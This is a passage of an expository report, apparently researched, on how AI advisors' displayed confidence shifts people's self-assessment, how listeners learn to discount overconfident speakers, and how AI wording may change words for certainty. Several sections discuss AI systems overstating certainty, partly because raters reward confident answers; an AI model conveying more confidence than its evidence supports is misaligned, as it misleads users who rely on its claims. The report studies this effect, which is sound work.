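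Study 4 tested whether justified confidence also spreads. Some participants saw a confident partner who ranked low, while others saw one who ranked as high as she claimed. The first group overestimated their own rank by 17.6 points and the second by 22.1, a difference that chance could explain. Participants therefore picked up their partner's confidence whether or not it was justified. Those who saw the low-ranking partner knew she was too confident, and they rated such partners as the least influential.

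In Study 5, the researchers invited participants back without warning, an average of 71 hours later, and did not remind them of the partner's confidence. The difference between the groups' self-rankings on the weight task had shrunk by 40%, but mainly because people who had seen the modest partner ranked themselves higher than before. Those who had seen the confident partner barely changed. Only half of the original participants returned, in about equal numbers from each group.

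People who had seen the confident partner also ranked themselves higher on an unrelated word puzzle, though this result is less certain (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.7 points). The increase wasn't harmful on average, because most people ranked themselves too low on the puzzle and the increase brought them closer to the truth. A general rise in confidence makes people overconfident only on tasks where they don't already underrate themselves.

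Anchoring could explain part of these results, since people who have just seen the number 90 may give a higher number themselves. But in Study 6 the same numbers had little effect when they came from a student at a rival university, which anchoring alone would not explain. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have guessed they were expected to imitate their partner, although in several of the studies participants were paid for accurate self-rankings, which gave them a reason not to imitate.

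### Confidence borrowed from an AI

If people take on confidence only from members of their own group, they might ignore a machine's confidence. Working with a machine may even make people doubt themselves. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants performed equally well but were less confident when they believed their partner was a machine.

*As Confidence Aligns* tested whether people take on an AI's confidence and keep it. In the study, 270 people in the United States used eight facts about a person, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, with different people to judge in each block. In the second block, they gave their own prediction before seeing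 the AI's prediction and confidence.

The AI played one of three roles. It advised some participants, who could then change their answers. It acted as an equal partner to others, and the more confident of the two predictions counted. For the rest, the AI made the decision and participants only watched. Half of the people in each group also learned after every question whether they had been right.

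The researchers measured how far each person's average confidence in their own predictions was from the AI's average of 80.4%. The table shows how this distance changed from the first block, in standard deviations. A negative number means people's confidence moved closer to the AI's.

| Participants | While working with the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Without feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 |
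| With feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 (not significant) |

Most of the shift in people's confidence remained after the AI was gone. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so just watching it make decisions seems to have been enough. Feedback weakened the alignment between people's confidence and the AI's, but we can't conclude that it removed the lasting effect. With feedback, the remaining change was in the same direction and a little under half as large as without it.

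The lasting shift was probably small, about 1.5 percentage points overall and 2 points without feedback. These estimates assume that the distances between people's confidence and the AI's varied about as much in the other conditions and blocks as they did in the second block when the AI served as an advisor, where the standard deviation was 5.2 points. In the final decisions people made after seeing the AI's prediction, their average confidence was 3 points from the AI's, compared with about 8 points for their first answers.

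The experiment had no group that did all three blocks without AI, and none that used an AI with a different level of displayed confidence. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so if practice alone had made them more confident, they would also have moved toward 80.4%. The researchers reply that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. But people who report unusually high confidence in one block tend to report lower confidence in the next anyway, which weakens this evidence. Andreassen and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence because their partners pulled people's confidence in both directions, but participants thought those partners were human.

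### An honest AI can make people overconfident

The AI in *As Confidence Aligns* did nothing wrong. It was right on 32 of the 40 questions, or 80%, and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was about as well calibrated overall as an advisor can be. But participants working without its help were right only 63.85% of the time. Someone who fully adopted its confidence for her own predictions would therefore be overconfident by

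80.4 − 63.85 ≈ 16.5 percentage points

which is slightly more than the 15-point gap in the report's opening example. She would have taken over a confidence level that fits the AI's ability and applied it to her own.

More generally, let a be a person's unaided accuracy, c her initial confidence and k the confidence the AI displays. If she moves a share s of the way toward the AI, her new overconfidence is

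(1 − s)(c − a) + s(k − a)

The first term is what remains of her original overconfidence. The second depends on the gap between the AI's confidence and her own accuracy. If the AI is well calibrated, this gap is the difference between their accuracies. For example, a person might be right 64% of the time and have 64% confidence in her answers. If her confidence moved a tenth of the way toward that of a well-calibrated AI with 80.4% accuracy, she would become overconfident by 1.6 percentage points. With a well-calibrated AI at 97% accuracy, the increase would be 3.3 points.

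Better AI systems could therefore do more harm to people's self-assessment, even if developers calibrate them perfectly. This assumes that people match their confidence to a far superior advisor's as much as to that of an advisor closer to their own level. They may not, since few people feel better at chess after watching a computer win. But in Cheng and colleagues' fourth study, participants picked up at least as much confidence from a partner at the 91st percentile as from one at the 24th, so superior skill alone doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

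The experiment's calibration results fit this account but don't show how much harm the AI did. In the last block, 194 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Among people in this group with the same accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors. This is almost bound to be true because their confidence lay between their accuracy and the AI's confidence, so being closer to the AI's confidence meant being further from their own accuracy. Among the 29 people who were more confident than the AI and the 47 who were underconfident, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had smaller errors.

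More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first block (r = 0.17), but accuracy and confidence were almost unrelated by the last block (r = 0.03). The relationship was weak from the start, and the researchers didn't test whether the decline was larger than chance would produce. They also didn't test whether the average calibration error rose from the first block to the last.

Overconfident people tend to rely on AI advice too little, and this experiment fits that pattern. When the AI served as an advisor, participants with larger calibration errors more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, and their final decisions were less accurate. They were also less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. These are correlations, but they suggest that an AI could make people more confident in themselves and so weaken its own influence.

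*As Confidence Aligns* suggests giving overconfident users an AI that displays less confidence. In this experiment, a displayed confidence of 65% would have been close to participants' own accuracy, so copying it would have done them little harm. But it would have understated the AI's reliability by 15 points. When Li and colleagues understated an AI's confidence in an experiment with city photos, participants rejected good advice and lost about 5 points of accuracy. The most accurate confidence level for an AI to display can therefore differ from the safest one for users to copy. An interface could instead show both how often the AI is right and how often people are right without it.

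### Other ways AI help distorts self-assessment

AI can also change people's answers. In 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported experiments with 1,401 people. Those who worked with a biased AI became more biased in their own judgments, while those who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate. If an AI raises people's skill along with their confidence, their calibration does not necessarily get worse. In *As Confidence Aligns*, though, participants were no more accurate in the last block than in the first.

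Much of the other evidence concerns people who still have the AI's help. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants overestimated their scores on logic problems they had just solved with ChatGPT. Nobody then tested the participants on new problems without it, so we don't know whether they also overestimated what they could do alone.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, the plans that made people more confident in their own planning came without a confidence figure, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use. The increase seems limited to the event the plan was for. The researchers asked, "How confident were you in planning this event?", and people who had just used an AI's plan might reasonably have included its help in their answers, so it is unclear what the ratings meant.

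Even before chatbots existed, people had trouble separating their own knowledge from outside help. The same paper cites studies in which searching the internet made people more confident in their own knowledge. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on why this happens. Participants judged their own ability more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to get it. A delay gives people time to notice that they don't know the answer. An AI summary at the top of search results removes both safeguards because it appears immediately and without a request.

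AI help can also make people underconfident. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, gave people diagnostic problems with different kinds of support. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided. People became overconfident when they handed over only the judgment, but underconfident when they also handed over the work of remembering information. Perhaps people who still do part of the work take credit for all of it, while those who delegate almost everything no longer feel responsible for a good result.

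People's confidence sometimes matches their accuracy better while they have the AI's help. In the second experiment in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 159 people made 20 income predictions alone and then another 20 with or without AI help. Accuracy and calibration both improved when people answered first and then saw the AI's prediction. *Beyond Awareness* attributes this to excessive agreement with the AI, since participants adopted both its answers and its confidence. The adopted confidence can suit the adopted answers quite well, but it becomes a problem if people keep it after they lose access to those answers.

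### Whether small shifts add up

Whether a lasting shift of 1.5 or 2 points grows with daily use depends on how much of it fades between uses. Suppose that each use moves a person a share s of the remaining distance toward the AI's confidence, and that a share f of her total shift fades before the next use. If the AI's confidence was originally G points above hers, her shift just before each new use eventually levels off at

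(1 − f) s G / [1 − (1 − f)(1 − s)]

As rough values for this formula, let G be the 16.5 points from the income experiment and s be one tenth. In Cheng and colleagues' fifth study, the difference between the groups shrank by 40% over about three days. If borrowed confidence faded at the same rate, a person who used the AI every third day would level off at a shift of 2.2 points. A daily user would lose about 16% between uses and level off at 5.8 points. Without fading, she would eventually reach 16.5 points.

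These are illustrations, because nobody has measured s and f in the same people. The fading rate comes from how people ranked themselves at guessing weights after seeing another person's ranking, and people's confidence in their answers may fade faster or slower. People who get used to an AI might also pay less attention to its confidence, which would lower s over time. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign people to either use an AI or do without it for weeks, and regularly test both groups on new questions without help.

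Everyday use also differs from these experiments in how an AI conveys confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* displayed a percentage beside every prediction, and participants rated themselves on the same kind of scale, which made the AI's confidence easy to copy. Chatbots rarely give percentages, and a user who asks about a lease usually doesn't rate her own confidence first. People might still learn from unhedged answers that a competent reply contains no doubt, but those answers might also not change how people see their own ability. The experiments' tasks were also unfamiliar and low-stakes. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans has far more evidence about her own ability than someone who has just learned to guess incomes, so an AI's confidence should affect her less.

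### Ways to limit the effect

Telling people whether their answers were right is the only one of these countermeasures that researchers have tested against confidence borrowed from an AI. This feedback gives people direct evidence of their accuracy, so they have less need to infer it from an advisor's confidence. Friedemann and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since participants' private confidence didn't follow their partner's when they learned the right answers. But these experiments gave correct feedback after every question, and people seldom get such feedback when they take advice about a lease or a rash.

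Two other countermeasures make people examine their confidence before they state it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared these with feedback, using the same income task but without an AI. They randomly assigned 241 people to four groups. One group had to say which facts about a person favored the opposite prediction, and why their own prediction might be wrong. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. A third group began with 20 extra practice questions, learning after each one whether their confidence had suited the result, and then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The control group only made predictions.

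Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both reduced calibration error compared with the control group. Betting didn't reduce it significantly, but the stakes were tiny, since 10 coins were worth only 5 cents. People in all three groups also made more accurate predictions than the control group, probably because they thought more carefully. The feedback group also had the advantage of 20 practice questions.

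Considering the opposite doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so people could use it where feedback is unavailable. An AI system could ask a user for the best reason she might be wrong before giving its own view. But participants found this method more complex and mentally demanding than the others, and many users would probably skip it for everyday questions.

Feedback on calibration doesn't always help. In Cau and Spano's second experiment, everyone learned after the first 20 questions whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Those who then continued without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. This suggests that telling people they are overconfident may not be enough to change how they judge the next question. The result doesn't directly contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared people with and without feedback, while Cau and Spano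 compared the same people's earlier and later answers.

Ma and colleagues then tested calibration methods with an AI present. People made better decisions and rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, but they accepted its wrong answers as often as before. People may also not realize that they need such methods. In the experiment without AI, the control group had the worst calibration, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than did people who had considered the opposite or received feedback.

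## Whether people learn to discount an overconfident advisor

A consistent bias is the easiest kind of error to correct. If an AI system's "very likely" claims come true 70% of the time, a user who has noticed this can read the phrase as 70% without being misled. This is the strongest objection to the worry about overconfident AI advice, because people make such corrections all the time, as when they learn that a friend's "five minutes" means twenty.

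She could instead trust the AI less and move a smaller share of the way toward its advice, but this is cruder. Suppose the evidence supports 70% confidence in a claim and the AI conveys 85%. If she starts at 50%, giving the advice a weight of 0.57 happens to bring her to 70%. If she starts at 80%, any weight above zero moves her further from 70%, whereas reading the AI's phrase as 70% would move her closer. Lower trust also leads people to underuse good advice, as happened when Li and colleagues told participants that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated.

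### Learning what a speaker means by "probably"

Listener adaptation means learning how a particular speaker uses a word and interpreting it accordingly. *I know what you’re probably going to say*, by Schuster and Degen, tested this with pictures of gumball machines. In each scene, a child asks for a blue or an orange gumball. She can't see what the machine holds, but the adult beside her can, and answers with something like "You might get a blue one" or "You'll probably get a blue one". Participants can also see the machine's contents, so they know the true probability.

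In the first experiment, 420 people rated how likely the adult was to use various phrases, and they disagreed before they had heard anyone speak. One participant expected "probably" only when more than 75% of the gumballs were the right color, while another preferred it to "might" as soon as the share passed 50%. Because people start from different readings, no single correction would suit all of them.

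Another 80 people then watched 20 short videos of one speaker, who was cautious for half of them and confident for the other half:

| Gumballs of the right color | Cautious speaker | Confident speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | – | "Might" (5 videos) |
| 60% | "Might" (10 videos) | "Probably" (10 videos) |
| 90% | "Probably" (5 videos) | – |
| 100% | "You'll get" (5 videos) | "You'll get" (5 videos) |

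Afterwards, participants predicted what the speaker would say about a range of machines. For a 60% machine, those who had watched the cautious speaker expected "might", and those who had watched the confident speaker expected "probably". The difference was smaller but still present when the researchers repeated the experiment with equal numbers of "might" and "probably", which suggests that participants had not simply learned which word each speaker used more often.

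A third experiment tested how people then interpreted the speaker's words. After watching the balanced set of videos, 80 new participants heard the speaker use a phrase and spread ten coins over nine machines, according to how likely the speaker was to have been looking at each. Those who had watched the confident speaker inferred lower probabilities from both "might" and "probably", so after only 25 videos they had begun to discount a speaker who said "probably" too readily. The test statistics imply that the groups differed by about 1.3 standard deviations for "might" and 0.9 for "probably".

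### Thresholds and preferences

Schuster and Degen explain this with a model in which each phrase has a threshold, the lowest probability at which a speaker is willing to use it. Speakers also differ in how much they like or avoid a phrase. The researchers illustrate both differences with three imaginary speakers:

| Speaker | "Might" starts at | "Probably" starts at | "Almost certainly" starts at | What "probably" conveys |
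|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60% to 90% |
| B | 30% | 75% | 95% | 75% to 95% |
| C | 30% | 75% | 95%, but C avoids the phrase | 75% to 100% |

"Probably" has an upper limit when the speaker would use a stronger phrase for anything higher. A, for example, says "almost certainly" above 90%. C's "probably" has no upper limit, because C avoids the stronger phrase even when it applies. A listener who applied A's thresholds to B's "probably" would take it to mean about 75%, the middle of A's range, but the middle of B's range is 85%.

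The model turns this reasoning into numbers. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, a phrase with threshold θ narrows the possibilities to a range of width 1 − θ. The speaker chooses among the phrases that apply, with chances proportional to

exp(λ × [log(1 / (1 − θ)) − cost])

where the cost is the speaker's reluctance to use the phrase and λ is how consistently the speaker picks the best one. Answers in the first experiment gave a λ of about 2.2. When the probability is 70%, speaker A can use either "might" or "probably". "Probably" narrows the range to 40 points and "might" only to 90, so at equal cost A says "probably" about six times as often. A listener works backward from the phrase to the probability. With each new example, she shifts her beliefs toward the thresholds and costs that best explain the speaker's choices. (The full model gives her a range of possible thresholds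 for each phrase instead of a single number.)

The researchers compared versions of the model in which listeners learned only thresholds, only costs, both or neither. The version with both best predicted people's readings in the third experiment, accounting for 93% of the variation in the average answers, compared with 89% for either kind of learning alone and 66% for neither. In one earlier experiment, learning thresholds alone fitted the averages better, but learning both scored best every time on the statistical measure the researchers trust more.

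Learning about preferences could matter a lot with AI systems, because most of their answers contain no hedge. A listener who knows that a system rarely says "probably" has no reason to take its plain statements as a sign of certainty, just as C's listener doesn't take "probably" to rule out 98%.

However, these experiments made learning far easier than everyday advice does, because every video showed the probability itself. The tenant who asks about a lease clause finds out at most whether the claim was true. The speakers also always knew what the gumball machine contained, so participants were learning how each speaker used words and did not have to detect bad estimates. Cao and Schuster point out in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions* that earlier studies of this kind involved two steps, judging a scene and then describing it. Participants may therefore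 have learned partly how a speaker judges gumball machines, which would tell them little about what that speaker means by "probably" on another subject.

### What an error costs a confident advisor

A confident advisor also loses more credibility after a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that errors in testimony hurt witnesses more if they had been confident about what they got wrong. In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that a witness's credibility depends on whether confidence matches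 accuracy, not on either alone. People seem to learn to judge this match as they get older. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six didn't.

The witnesses' errors were obvious and took no effort to discover. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined what happens when errors are harder to discover. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received an advisor's estimate and could then revise their own. They believed the advisor had seen full-body pictures. Confident advisors claimed to be 95% sure on average, and modest ones 30%. In the first study, 184 participants had an advisor who was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight each time.

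Participants rated the confident advisors who were always wrong as the least credible, at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for modest advisors with the same record. But the advisor's confidence made no significant difference to the weight participants gave the advice, which averaged 0.54 for inaccurate advisors and 0.84 for accurate ones. Even 0.54 is high for an advisor who has been wrong five times in a row, and it exceeds Bailey and colleagues' average of 0.39, perhaps because participants thought the advisor had better pictures.

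The second study, with 377 people, varied access to the advisor's record. Some participants learned after each photograph how close the advisor had been, some never learned, and some could pay one lottery ticket to find out. A perfect estimate earned two tickets.

| Feedback on the advisor | Weight on confident advice | Weight on modest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
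| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without free feedback, a confident tone again made advice more persuasive, whether or not the advisor was right. Participants who could pay for feedback did so on only 22% of occasions. They bought it less often for confident advisors, an average of 0.63 times over the five photographs, compared with 1.58 times for modest advisors. Overconfidence therefore discouraged the checks that would have exposed it. Participants who bought feedback gave confident and modest advice the same weight, but because they chose to buy it, they may already have been less impressed by confidence.

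Checking an AI's advice usually costs more than a lottery ticket. The tenant would have to consult a lawyer or wait for a court to rule. If people react to this cost as Sah and colleagues' participants did, they will check an AI's answers least when it sounds confident, which is when a hidden error does the most damage.

Some overconfident people keep their standing even after others find them out. In three studies, Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore found that group members still viewed someone positively after learning that she had overrated her own ability (*When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, 2013). These studies measured something different from the witness experiments, so the findings need not conflict. A witness matters to a jury only as a source of facts, while a colleague who is wrong about her ability can still seem energetic or pleasant to work with. People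 who use a chatbot because it is quick and friendly may likewise keep using it after they have caught it in errors.

Lower credibility also doesn't necessarily stop people from picking up an advisor's confidence, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment with an obviously overconfident partner showed. Someone could learn to distrust an AI's answers and still adopt its confident tone.

Distrust could also press advisors to stop overstating, because they would lose clients if they continued. For AI systems, this pressure depends on when people judge the advice. Raters who compare two chatbot answers during training often can't know how the advice would turn out, so they are in much the same position as the participants without feedback, who preferred confidence.

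### How many outcomes a user would need

How much experience would it take to notice an overstatement? Suppose a user expects an AI's "very likely" claims to come true 85% of the time, and the real rate is 70%. Over n claims, the standard error of the share she sees come true (its typical deviation from the real rate) is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / n)

With 50 claims, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is usually enough to tell the rates apart. If she stopped trusting the phrase once 13 of the 50 claims had proved wrong, she would have a 78% chance of catching the advisor who is right 70% of the time and a 3% chance of wrongly distrusting an honest one who is right 85% of the time.

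Smaller biases take much longer to detect, because the number of claims needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If the real rate were 80%, she would need about 340 claims to reach the same 2.3 standard errors. The shifts that matter most for a whole population could therefore be too small for any one user to notice.

If she keeps track of how often the claims come true, though, she can remove much of a large bias long before she could prove that it exists. Suppose her initial trust is worth as much as 20 earlier claims, of which 17 came true. After ten new claims with seven successes, her total would be 24 out of 30, so she would read the phrase as 80%. This would cut her expected excess Brier score from 0.0225 to about 0.012, even allowing for luck in which ten claims she saw. After 50 new claims with 35 successes, she would read it as 74%.

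If 50 users have each seen one outcome, their combined results are as informative as 50 outcomes seen by one user, provided the claims are of the same kind. A developer or a consumer organization could collect these results and publish how often an assistant's "very likely" proves right in each field. Users would no longer have to learn this from their own experience alone, but a developer with that information could also correct the assistant's wording.

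### Why AI advice is hard to learn from

An advisor being a machine doesn't seem to prevent learning, since participants in *Learning to Trust* learned even when the confidence signals were distorted. The obstacles come from how people use AI systems outside the laboratory.

Users see few of the outcomes they would need to recognize that an AI advisor is overconfident. If a user gets one "very likely" claim about her health or legal affairs each week and learns the truth about one in five, she will need nearly five years to see 50 outcomes. Those outcomes won't be a fair sample either. A tenant who follows bad advice and loses in court will remember it, while one who ignores good advice may never learn that it was right. Users must also remember how the AI worded each claim, and few people write that down.

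AI systems tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and a tally that mixes the two can hide both errors. Suppose three quarters of a system's "very likely" claims are easy ones that come true 97% of the time, and the rest are hard ones that come true 49% of the time. Overall, 85% come true, so a user who reads "very likely" as 85% would conclude that she was right, even if she kept careful track. If she instead learned from a run of hard questions to read it as 70%, she would apply that discount to the easy ones too. Her error on them would grow from 12 points to 27, and her excess Brier score on them would increase fivefold. She needs a separate tally for each kind of question, but she can't always tell which kind she is asking.

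The advisor also changes. A reader who had learned to discount an older GPT model's plain statements would have applied the same discount to the over-hedged revisions Liao and colleagues got from GPT-6-astra. People who switch between products face the same problem, and a company can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the assistant's name or appearance. Five years of outcomes would span many models, so most of the tally would come from models the user no longer consults.

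Listeners who know a speaker's motives can sometimes correct for bias without seeing whether the speaker turned out to be right. Schuster and Degen suggest that people might explain away a confident tone if they think the speaker wants to be encouraging. A user who believes that companies train chatbots to please could discount their answers from the first day. But she wouldn't know from this general suspicion how much to discount them, and on an easy question she might be wrong to discount them at all.

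### What weather forecasts show

Millions of people have long relied on a few shared weather forecasters, and they usually learn within a day whether it rained. Forecasters also have a well-known bias toward predicting rain, because viewers resent unexpected rain more than an unexpectedly dry day. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. These forecasts overstated the chance of rain but understated how sure people could be of a dry day. Silver also describes overconfidence among local television forecasters in Kansas City. When they gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time.

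People discount forecasts, but not very precisely. Residents of the American Northwest surveyed for Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2010) expected forecasts of extreme weather to be exaggerated, although the forecasts' record gave them little reason to. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Joslyn had people use advice from a computerized aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions and made people more willing to follow the advice.

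People who learn from false alarms to discount warnings can ignore one that is right. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). A tornado in an area with a higher share of false alarms, by one standard deviation, killed 12% to 29% more people than an otherwise similar one. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that residents had stopped taking shelter.

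None of these studies tested whether regular Weather Channel viewers learned to read "20%" as 5%. They measured trust, expectations and decisions, and the results look more like a general loss of trust than an accurate correction. If people correct this roughly for weather forecasts, which they can check by looking out of the window, they will probably do worse with legal or medical advice, which is harder to check.

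### Whether the discount stays with the AI

People who learn to discount an overconfident advisor could wrongly discount other speakers too. Schuster and Degen, in *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, showed 104 people 20 videos of a cautious speaker and 20 of a confident one. Participants adjusted to each speaker separately, expecting "probably" from the confident speaker at lower probabilities than from the cautious one, regardless of which speaker they had watched last.

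Participants didn't completely separate the two speakers, though. Their expectations for the two differed by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 1.26 between groups who had each watched a single speaker. Part of the reduction arose because participants' answers about one speaker influenced their answers about the other, but even in the first round of questions the difference was only 0.72. In a second experiment, a programming error gave each participant two speakers of the same type, and the difference between the cautious and confident groups grew to 1.68. If people had just mixed up who said what, it should have stayed near 1.26. Participants seem to have learned something about the situation as well as about each speaker, which pulled their expectations for two speakers who disagreed toward an average. The evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing separate experiments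 that differed in small ways.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then sees a doctor may also treat the two conversations as one situation. Suppose the chatbot's "very likely" claims are correct 70% of the time and the doctor's 85%. A patient who reads both as 85% has an excess Brier score of 0.0225 on the chatbot's claims and none on the doctor's. If she learns that the phrase is less reliable than she thought but doesn't distinguish between the chatbot and the doctor, she might read both as 77.5%. Her excess score would then be 0.0056 on each, halving her total excess score if the two made equal numbers of claims. But she would underestimate the doctor's reliability.

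Schuster and Degen leave open whether listeners extend what they have learned to speakers they haven't heard before. Researchers could test this with AI by having people use an assistant that says "very likely" too readily, showing them the outcomes, and then asking what the phrase means when a doctor says it. If people changed only how they interpret the assistant, learning would protect their judgment without making it harder for others to convey their confidence. If they also changed how they interpret the doctor, the doctor would need a stronger phrase than before to convey an 85% chance.

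## Whether the words for certainty are changing

If one patient discounted her doctor's "very likely" because a chatbot had overused the phrase, the doctor could give her a number instead. If most patients discounted it, the phrase would convey less certainty and the community's calibration norm would have changed. Detecting such a change requires evidence of what people take the phrase to mean, rather than how often they use it. A profession could halve its use of "may" because its evidence had improved, or because journal editors wanted bolder abstracts, while everyone still read the word as about 50%.

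A change in frequency can still lead to a change in meaning, depending on which claims gain or lose the word. Suppose human writers use "very likely" for claims that come true 85% of the time and AI systems use it for claims that come true 70% of the time. If AI systems write a share x of the "very likely" claims that people read, the phrase proves right at a rate of

0.85 − 0.15x

If x is one fifth, that is 82%. Readers who can't tell the two kinds of text apart would come to read the phrase as meaning 82%, if they adapt to the mixture as listeners adapt to a single speaker.

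Heavy hedging would push weak words the other way. If people use "may" for claims that are true half the time and AI systems attach it to facts that are true 97% of the time, the same one-fifth share would raise the word's average to about 59%. "May" and "very likely" would then be 23 points apart instead of 35, so readers would learn less from a writer's choice between them.

### How strong words lose their force

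Speakers often gain something by choosing a stronger word than they need. Dahl (2003), in *"Deflation" and "Inflation"*, compares this to a government that prints too much money. Both the value of a banknote and the meaning of a word rest on convention, so overusing either brings a short-term advantage and a long-term loss of value. Dahl's examples are titles, adjectives of praise and intensifiers (words that strengthen other words). Many English intensifiers have weakened through overuse. "Very" once meant "truly", and "terribly" once had to do with terror.

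Linguists don't agree on what to call a change in a word's force. Zimmer (2003), who opened the discussion of *"Deflation" and "Inflation"*, points out that some use "inflation" for a gain in force, as when a balloon swells, and others for a loss, as when money buys less. He also cites a change in a quantity word, a type of word close to probability words. In American English, "several" went from meaning a small but respectable number to meaning "a few".

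A word can also weaken when people start using a stronger one. Dahl notes that the title of duke loses value if a monarch appoints too many dukes, but also if the monarch creates the higher rank of grand duke. Similarly, if AI systems made "virtually certain" an everyday phrase, readers might start to take "very likely" as a sign of doubt, even if writers used "very likely" as before.

AI developers have the kind of short-term incentive that Dahl describes. A company whose raters prefer confident answers benefits from strong wording right away, but if words for certainty lose meaning as a result, everyone who uses them is affected.

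Online ratings offer a parallel. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. The sellers may have improved, but the researchers also describe pressure on buyers to give higher ratings. A buyer who doesn't want to harm a seller leaves an above-average rating, which raises the average, so the next considerate buyer has to go higher still, and the ratings become less informative.

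An earlier working paper on one marketplace, Filippas and Horton's *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributes some of the rise in scores to more satisfied buyers and at least 35% to 45% of it to lower standards. A change in the feedback system supports this explanation. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when the feedback suddenly became public.

If words for certainty lose force through overuse, speakers can invent stronger ones or switch to numbers. Star ratings have a fixed maximum, so once most sellers are near it, buyers can't rate an exceptional seller noticeably higher. Inflation in the words therefore wouldn't stop people from expressing certainty, but it would mislead them while some writers and readers still used the old meanings and others had adopted the new ones.

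### From television and chatbots to human speech

AI systems could dilute a phrase by producing a lot of text, but the effect would be much larger if people also picked up their wording and used it with each other. Television is a modest precedent for a medium that can't reply influencing how people speak. In Glasgow, more and more teenagers were saying "fink" for "think" and dropping the "l" sound from words like "milk", as in London's Cockney dialect. Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues report in *Television can also be a factor in language change* that both changes had been under way for some time and accelerated in the 1990s. Linguistic factors had very strong effects on both.

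Stuart-Smith's 2006 talk, *Investigating the role of TV in accent change*, linked the "fink" pronunciation both to engagement with *EastEnders*, a television drama set in London, and to opportunities for contact with people from southern England. In the University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change*, the researchers called for larger samples and closer study of the psychological mechanism. Television seems to have helped along a change that was already happening, which is a weaker effect than starting one. The change was also in pronunciation, which doesn't express probability, so speakers in Glasgow didn't have to revise what a word meant.

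ChatGPT's influence is easier to trace because of its unusual taste in words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, had several GPT models edit texts that people had written, such as scientific abstracts. They then gave each word a score,

ln[p(AI) / (1 − p(AI))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

where p is the share of edited or original texts that contain the word. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means that editing raised the odds of finding it in a text more than fiftyfold.

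The researchers looked for the high-scoring words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. They transcribed the recordings themselves, because YouTube seemed to have changed its transcription software over the years and its captions showed a sudden rise in "um". For the podcast analysis, they kept only conversations, in which people are less likely to read from a script that ChatGPT helped write.

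Researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They combined about 100 words that were close to "delve" in meaning and that GPT models neither favored nor avoided, weighting them to best match the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" rose well above this combination in the academic talks (p = 0.01). "Comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" rose too. The use of many of the highest-scoring words grew 25% to 50% a year, although the use of others barely changed.

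The rise of "delve" was statistically significant in podcasts about science and technology, business, and education, but not in those about religion or sports. This pattern is consistent with ChatGPT having the most influence where people use it most. But "delve" could also have become fashionable among academics and technology workers for some other reason. The method can't rule this out, because it assumes that only ChatGPT made the use of "delve" diverge from that of its comparison words. The timing makes a coincidence less likely, since the gap between "delve" and those words was largest when the researchers set the starting date at ChatGPT's actual release.

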